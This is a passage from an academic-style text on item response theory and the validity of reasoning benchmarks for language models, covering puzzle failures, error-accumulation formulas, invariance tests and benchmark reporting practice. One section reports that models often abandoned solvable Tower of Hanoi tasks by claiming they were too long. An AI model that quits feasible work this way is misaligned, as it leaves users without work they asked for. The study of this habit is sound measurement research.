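Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river. It solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Boat size explains much of this difference. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, so every actor stays with their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same simple procedure. With a boat for three, puzzles with more than five pairs have no solution, and few sequences of moves solve the five-pair puzzle. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of the steps these items require, and the table of item features has to include boat size.

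The same team asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short. Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about 8 or more disks. Answer length therefore does not fully explain the failures, though the model had to get every move right over the whole sequence.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) counted failures where a model gave up separately from those where it made a mistake. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models judge whether each failed attempt ended with a claim that the task was too long. This was so for 73 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, two of the models on which Shojaee and colleagues had based their conclusions. The share was 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

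A model that gives up might also have failed if it had continued, so we cannot tell from these figures how many puzzles the models could have solved. But further training on successful attempts without such claims reduced this kind of failure by more than half, which suggests that much of it was a habit. If an LLTM were fitted to all the failures together, its estimate of the effect of the number of disks would include the effect of this habit.

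Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle by always using 10 disks and asking for the first c moves. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not work, and the prompt included a simple rule for which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

They explain this with small errors in the network's attention that add up and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which errors can go. For q = 2, it simplifies to:

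P(all correct) = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the formula with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high at first and then drops steeply. On a graph this looks like a collapse of reasoning, although the procedure is the same at every length. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results well. This supports the view that execution errors cause the drop, but it doesn't prove the proposed mechanism, since other formulas produce similar curves. They also got comparably good fits under a different assumption about how errors add up.

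Research on these puzzles has since moved towards separate measures. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes the same four puzzles by how fast their solutions grow, how many actions are possible and how local each change is. These measures are better candidates for columns than size alone, provided researchers can build puzzles in which they vary independently.

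### When harder items change the procedure

A feature can also measure the intended steps on easy items but not on hard ones. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the rules of an invented language and asked whether a string of symbols followed them. Standard methods for this task take a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by eight. The team generated many sets of rules and kept 200, chosen so that the number of rules, the number of symbols and other features were as weakly correlated as possible across the sets.

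The models, which included OpenAI's o3, did well on small sets of rules and short strings. On harder items, they wrote less reasoning and moved from systematic methods to guessing. An LLTM with a column for string length would average over solvers that parse the string and solvers that guess. The researcher should estimate the basic parameters on the easier items, then check whether they predict accuracy on the harder ones.

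Raju and Netrapalli used this kind of check successfully when their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The model's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and they suspected that it used different algorithms for different lengths. When they prompted it to use a single digit-by-digit algorithm, accuracy followed the formula. This supports their explanation but doesn't show how Gemini adds without that instruction.

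### Coding what is visible

Green and Smith advised researchers in 1987 to remove solvers and items that do not fit the Rasch model before fitting an LLTM, because they may involve alternative strategies. Their advice points to a general objection to the method, that the LLTM is supposed to describe what solvers do, but analysts code what they can see in an item, such as its rules, disks or entries.

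Removing misfitting solvers only partly answers this objection. The basic parameters then describe only the solvers who remain, and if every solver uses the same shortcut, none will be identified as misfitting. Removal is also not an option when the only solver is a single language model.

The best reply is that the link between a visible feature and a hidden step is a testable hypothesis. Suppose a researcher claims that matrix items with more rules are harder because solvers infer the rules one by one. Those items should then remain harder when the amount of text, the numbers and the options stay the same. Solvers should make errors that fit a missed rule, and the effect should extend to new combinations of features. Carpenter, Just and Shell had this kind of support from eye movements and spoken comments before anyone built an LLTM on their theory. The reply is convincing only to the extent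 that researchers run such tests, and they can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of.

The following table lists the faults discussed here and ways to check for them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the same row in the Q-matrix differ in difficulty by more than chance | A missing operation, or an incidental that matters | Compare the differences with text length, position and number size, then vary the suspected feature alone |
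| Solvers beat chance when they see only the options | The options give away the answer | Balance the attributes across options and repeat the test |
| A feature matters in multiple-choice items but not in open-ended ones | Its effect comes from choosing among options | Add columns for the options or remove them |
| Accuracy falls as stated complexity rises, but the arithmetic or the search also changes | The column measures several operations | Build items that vary each of them separately |
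| Accuracy on whole answers falls as the number of required parts rises | Independent errors multiply | Score each part and compare the results with pⁿ |
| Solvers manage 100 moves in one puzzle but not 10 in another | The number of moves is the wrong scale | Add columns for the choices at each move and for the constraints |
| Every solver fails above a certain size | Impossible items or an output limit | Solve every item with a program and count the tokens the answer needs |
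| Reasoning traces get shorter as items get harder | Solvers give up or guess | Classify the failures and analyse each kind separately |
| Accuracy rises and falls erratically with length | The solver changes its procedure | Prescribe one procedure and see whether the pattern becomes regular |

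## Whether the process model holds across solvers and scores predict anything else

A process model that explains item difficulty for one group of solvers may not hold for another. In Luxembourg, for example, carrying made sums harder in Grade 3 but had no significant effect in Grade 5. Before researchers use basic parameters to predict how hard new items will be for another group, they need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that items and operations have the same relative difficulty in both groups. One group can still be better overall, because an advantage that is the same on every item counts as ability and doesn't change the basic parameters.

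### Comparing the basic parameters of two groups

The researcher fits the LLTM to each group separately, and then to both groups together with a single set of basic parameters. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the separate fits with the shared one. In this invented example, two groups take the same matrix test, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.10:

| Operation or feature | Group A | Group B |
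|---|---|---|
| Each additional rule | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Abstract correspondence | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Overlay | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The log-likelihoods are −5,210.4 for group A and −4,876.1 for group B, or −10,086.5 in total. With shared parameters, the log-likelihood drops to −10,095.6. Twice the difference is 18.2, well above the critical value of 7.81 for three extra parameters, so the test rejects invariance.

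To find out which operation is responsible, the researcher can plot group B's estimates against group A's. Under invariance, the points lie close to the line where the two estimates are equal. Here the points for rules and overlay are close to this line, but the point for abstraction is far below it. If all the points lay on a line through zero with a slope of, say, 0.5, group B's answers might just be noisier. Guessing, for example, shrinks all the estimates without changing which operations are hard.

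A few odd items can also cause a difference in one parameter. If the test has only four abstract items and two contain a symbol that only group B knows, abstraction will look easier for group B. The researcher should check whether items with the same row in the Q-matrix differ between the groups by the same amount.

Matrix tests have done fairly well in comparisons across populations. Baghaei and Kubinger cite three studies of the Viennese Matrices Test, by Piswanger, Nährer and Habon, in which the basic parameters stayed "more or less, stable across populations". They give no figures, so this supports only rough stability. Matrices are a favourable case, because abstract figures depend little on what people have learned. Malda, van de Vijver and Temane (2010), in *Rugby versus soccer in South Africa*, found that familiarity with the content of cognitive tests contributed to differences in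 scores between cultures. The cover stories in Luxembourg's mathematics items may have a similar effect.

Dropping items that function differently between groups, as Loe and colleagues did with six number-series items, can make a test look more stable than its theory is. This is reasonable when the aim is a fair test, but the dropped items may be the best evidence that the groups solve some problems differently.

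### People and language models

*Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, treats invariance as a precondition for comparing people's scores with those of language models. Its example is a personality test, but the requirement also applies to reasoning tests. Recent studies have mostly compared the difficulty of whole items or tasks, not the basic parameters of operations.

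Measures of difficulty for humans and for language models agree moderately at best. For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the average accuracy of language models, meaning that models tend to solve fewer of the problems people rate as hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from language models' answers and compared it with several human measures. The correlations were weakly positive on ARC, a set of science questions, and mostly zero or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

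*HUME* (2025) compared human and model performance on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the models and ranged from 0.30 to 0.57, with GPT-5 at 0.47. With 19 data points, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8.

An earlier study, *GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024), found an even poorer match. It gave models China's college entrance exam and tried to predict their scores with a Rasch curve based on question difficulty. The R-squared was −0.23, so the curve predicted worse than guessing the average score every time. The models did about as well on hard questions as on easy ones, and their scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. But the difficulty values came from expert annotations and comparisons made partly by language models, not from students' results. Ratings are an imperfect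 measure of difficulty even for people, so they may explain some of the mismatch in this study and in *RIDE*.

A language model's estimates of how hard items are for students are no substitute for data from students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models' estimates tended to agree with one another without matching student data any better.

In their work on simulated pupils, Zhou and colleagues review studies in which models answered test items themselves. The models often preserved much of the order of item difficulty, but how much varied widely across subjects and tests. In one of these studies, ten language models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian exam with 1,031 items. That alone does not violate invariance, which concerns only relative difficulty.

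The closest comparison for matrix rules used small vision networks, not language models. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) gave 130 items covering 13 pairs of rules to 25 people and to a network called SCL, which had not trained on those rules. Each item required choosing which of two rows of pictures followed the same rule as a given row of three. People got 27.0 percent wrong and SCL 26.8 percent. Across the 13 pairs, SCL's error rates correlated 0.62 with people's and 0.90 with people's response times. Three other types of network did not reproduce the human pattern. The team picked SCL because it already matched the known order of difficulty for people across three broad kinds of rule, so the result partly reflects that choice.

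### What a mismatch or a match means

If an operation is hard for people but easy for a language model, the model may use different steps, have had much more practice with the same steps, or have seen the items before. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists prior exposure to items among the threats to validity, because a model that recognises an item may answer it without using the ability the item is meant to measure.

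A process-based test can separate some of these explanations. If the operations are equally hard for both groups but a few published items are unusually easy for the model, the model has probably seen those items, and its advantage should disappear on new items built from the same structures. If a basic parameter still differs on new items, the model may use a different procedure or have had more practice with that operation. Practice with an operation carries over to new items, so to separate these two possibilities the researcher needs items on which the procedures would lead to different wrong answers.

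How an item is presented can also change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested language models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Translation leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so a process model with only arithmetic operations predicts the same relative difficulties in every language. But on average across ten languages, 48.3 percent of the items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 units, which would change a 50 percent chance of success to about 76 or 24 percent. Some of this is estimation error, because the average ignores the direction of the shifts, so random errors don't cancel out. A researcher who gives people and models different versions of an item could mistake such shifts for a difference in reasoning.

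A match between the items that people and a model find difficult is limited evidence that they use the same process, because the same items are often hard under different procedures. Extra rules in a matrix, for example, may strain people's memory but only add chances for error in a model. Across items with one to five rules, difficulty for people and difficulty for the model could still correlate almost perfectly. In Shang and colleagues' task, SCL turned each row into a list of numbers and chose the option whose numbers were closest to those of the sample row. People may instead name the rule and check it. With either method, rules that produce similar rows are harder to tell apart.

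Comparing items with the same number of rules would be more informative, because the number of rules could not cause a correlation. A correlation among these items would mean that people and the model share a source of difficulty that the Q-matrix doesn't list.

### What the scores correlate with

A researcher can also check a test's nomothetic span, which is how its scores relate to other measures. After the number-series items, 390 of Loe and colleagues' participants took a 16-item general ability test from the International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR). The table shows how number-series scores correlated with the whole ICAR test and with each of its four parts.

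| ICAR test | Form A (284 people) | Form B (106 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Letter and number series | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Matrices | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Rotating objects in three dimensions | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Random error in either test lowers these correlations. To correct for it, Loe and colleagues divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For Form A and the whole ICAR test, this gives 0.60 / √(0.85 × 0.68), or 0.79. The corrected correlation for Form B is 0.84.

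The number-series items therefore share a lot with general ability. The evidence that they measure finding patterns in series is weaker. If they did, they should correlate most strongly with the ICAR's own series items. In Form A, their correlation with those items was only slightly higher than with the matrices, and in Form B, their correlation with object rotation was higher. Each part has only four items, so chance could easily explain these differences.

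The correlations also provide no evidence for the Q-matrix, because the ability estimates depend on how many items people get right, not on which operations the items require. The estimates from the Rasch model and the LLTM correlated at 0.998. With a meaningless Q-matrix, the number-series scores would have correlated with the ICAR test almost as strongly.

### When a new design changes the process

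Redesigning a test to change how people solve it could also change what the scores correlate with. Embretson (1996), in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, compared two tests in which people match a flat pattern to the solid object it folds into. In the older test, the DAT-S, people could rule out many wrong options by spotting a mismatched detail, without mentally folding the pattern. Embretson designed the wrong options of the newer test, the SLAT, so that this shortcut would fail.

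She randomly assigned students to take one of the two tests first, then eight tests of spatial and verbal abilities. After she removed outliers, the groups had 97 and 90 people. She expected the DAT-S to depend more on linguistic coding, the ability to put symbols or shapes into words. The table gives the loadings from her statistical model, which measure how strongly each test is related to an underlying ability.

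| Ability | DAT-S | SLAT |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic coding | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Spatial visualization | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Embretson concluded that designing items from a process model can change a test's nomothetic span. The loadings fit this conclusion, but she did not report a significance test of their difference. If they were ordinary correlations, a gap as large as 0.19 would occur by chance about one time in eight in samples of this size. The one test that defined linguistic coding correlated 0.41 with the DAT-S and 0.44 with the SLAT, so the difference appears only after the statistical model separates coding from the other abilities.

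Processing can also change while the correlations stay the same. In *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, Weber, Jelen and colleagues (2026) had people build the answer to each matrix from a kit of symbols and recorded how long they paused between rules. In the first study, people who were good at switching between tasks took shorter pauses between two different rules, but not when the same rule came twice in a row. This effect appeared only in people who worked through the items rule by rule.

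In a second study, 258 people took a traditional test with no repeated rules and a new one that repeated some rules. Scores on the two tests correlated 0.87. Both tests also correlated −0.23 with school grades, which is negative because lower grades are better in Germany. These correlations alone would not have shown that task switching mattered for some steps and not others. The new test reduced the need for switching but did not remove it, because it still contained many rule changes.

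### A counterpart for language models

An evaluator could give many language models the new test and other benchmarks and correlate the scores, but larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Suppose a matrix test and a vocabulary test each correlate 0.9 with the logarithm of model size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, between the two tests. If the observed correlation is 0.85, the correlation after controlling for size is only (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.21.

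*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, tries to solve this problem with results from a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis, which explains correlations between benchmark scores by a few underlying capabilities, found one dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect the size of the language model. A second method, based on scaling laws, summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error. In Kearns's own statistical model, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and each score also has some error. His model balanced fit and simplicity better than factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method.

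Kearns's method is an improvement for claims about ability, but it can't support claims about process because it infers capabilities from task scores. It would assign the same capabilities to two language models with the same size and scores, even if they used different procedures. The method also needs each model's size, which companies often keep secret.

An experiment on a single model would avoid the effect of size. The evaluator could train the model further on items that require a particular operation, then check whether it improves on other tests that need the operation but not on tests that don't. The result would describe only the trained model, since training might also change how it solves the items. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that correlations between measures can shift with the model, prompt, answer format and temperature, so the evaluator should repeat either kind of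 study under several settings.

### Three accounts of what validity requires

Researchers disagree about which of this evidence a valid test needs. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity. They require different evidence for, for example, the claim that a test measures how well a language model infers the rules of a matrix one at a time.

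Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, which relates it to other constructs and to observations. The matrix test would have to behave as the network predicts, so items with more rules should be harder, for example, and scores should correlate more strongly with other reasoning tests than with vocabulary. Borsboom objects that a network gives a term meaning without showing that it refers to anything real, and that few psychological terms can be identified unambiguously this way. The objection is serious for process claims because two solvers with different procedures can fit the same network.

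Messick and Kane developed an argument-based account of validity, which evaluates an interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself. The evaluator has to justify each inference from the answers to the claim, including the inferences that the Q-matrix columns measure the intended steps and that the results rule out rival procedures. Critics say this account makes validity too broad by including the consequences of using the scores. Freiesleben adds that it gives little help in defining what the test measures. A process model largely answers Freiesleben's criticism because it states the steps in advance.

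Borsboom and his colleagues argue that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. For the matrix test to meet this requirement, some part of the language model would have to infer rules, and weakening that part should lower the scores in the predicted way. *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that the requirement is especially important for language models, because good test statistics don't show that a score refers to anything in the model.

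Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. This is a good objection to the claim that a test measures reasoning in general. It is weaker against claims about a single operation, such as carrying, which researchers can look for in the network and change.

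Some researchers treat the accounts as complementary, but Freiesleben considers the nomological one the best foundation for current work on language models. He recommends that researchers draw up the network before writing a benchmark. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. He argues that using this theory keeps the word "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning. Researchers can also test a detailed network more easily on language models than on people, because one model can take any number of tests.

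Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may be related to other abilities differently in language models than in people. If a reasoning test's scores don't correlate with other abilities as the theory of human abilities predicts, researchers can't tell from the correlations whether the test is flawed or the theory doesn't hold for language models. A match could also mislead them, because the theory predicts that different abilities correlate, and scores from language models of different sizes would correlate even if the abilities had nothing in common except that they improve with size.

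### What benchmark developers report

Few benchmark papers provide the evidence that any of these accounts requires. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41 percent of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Of all the papers, 53.4 percent gave evidence for construct validity, 35.2 percent compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

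About 39 percent of the benchmarks chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of reusing existing questions with AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. In a process model, number size would be a possible radical, and AIME keeps it at its easiest level.

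The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample came from a keyword search of leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and companies' internal tests. The 53.4 percent counts papers that offered any evidence of validity, even just that the tasks come from real work, so the share with strong evidence is probably much lower.
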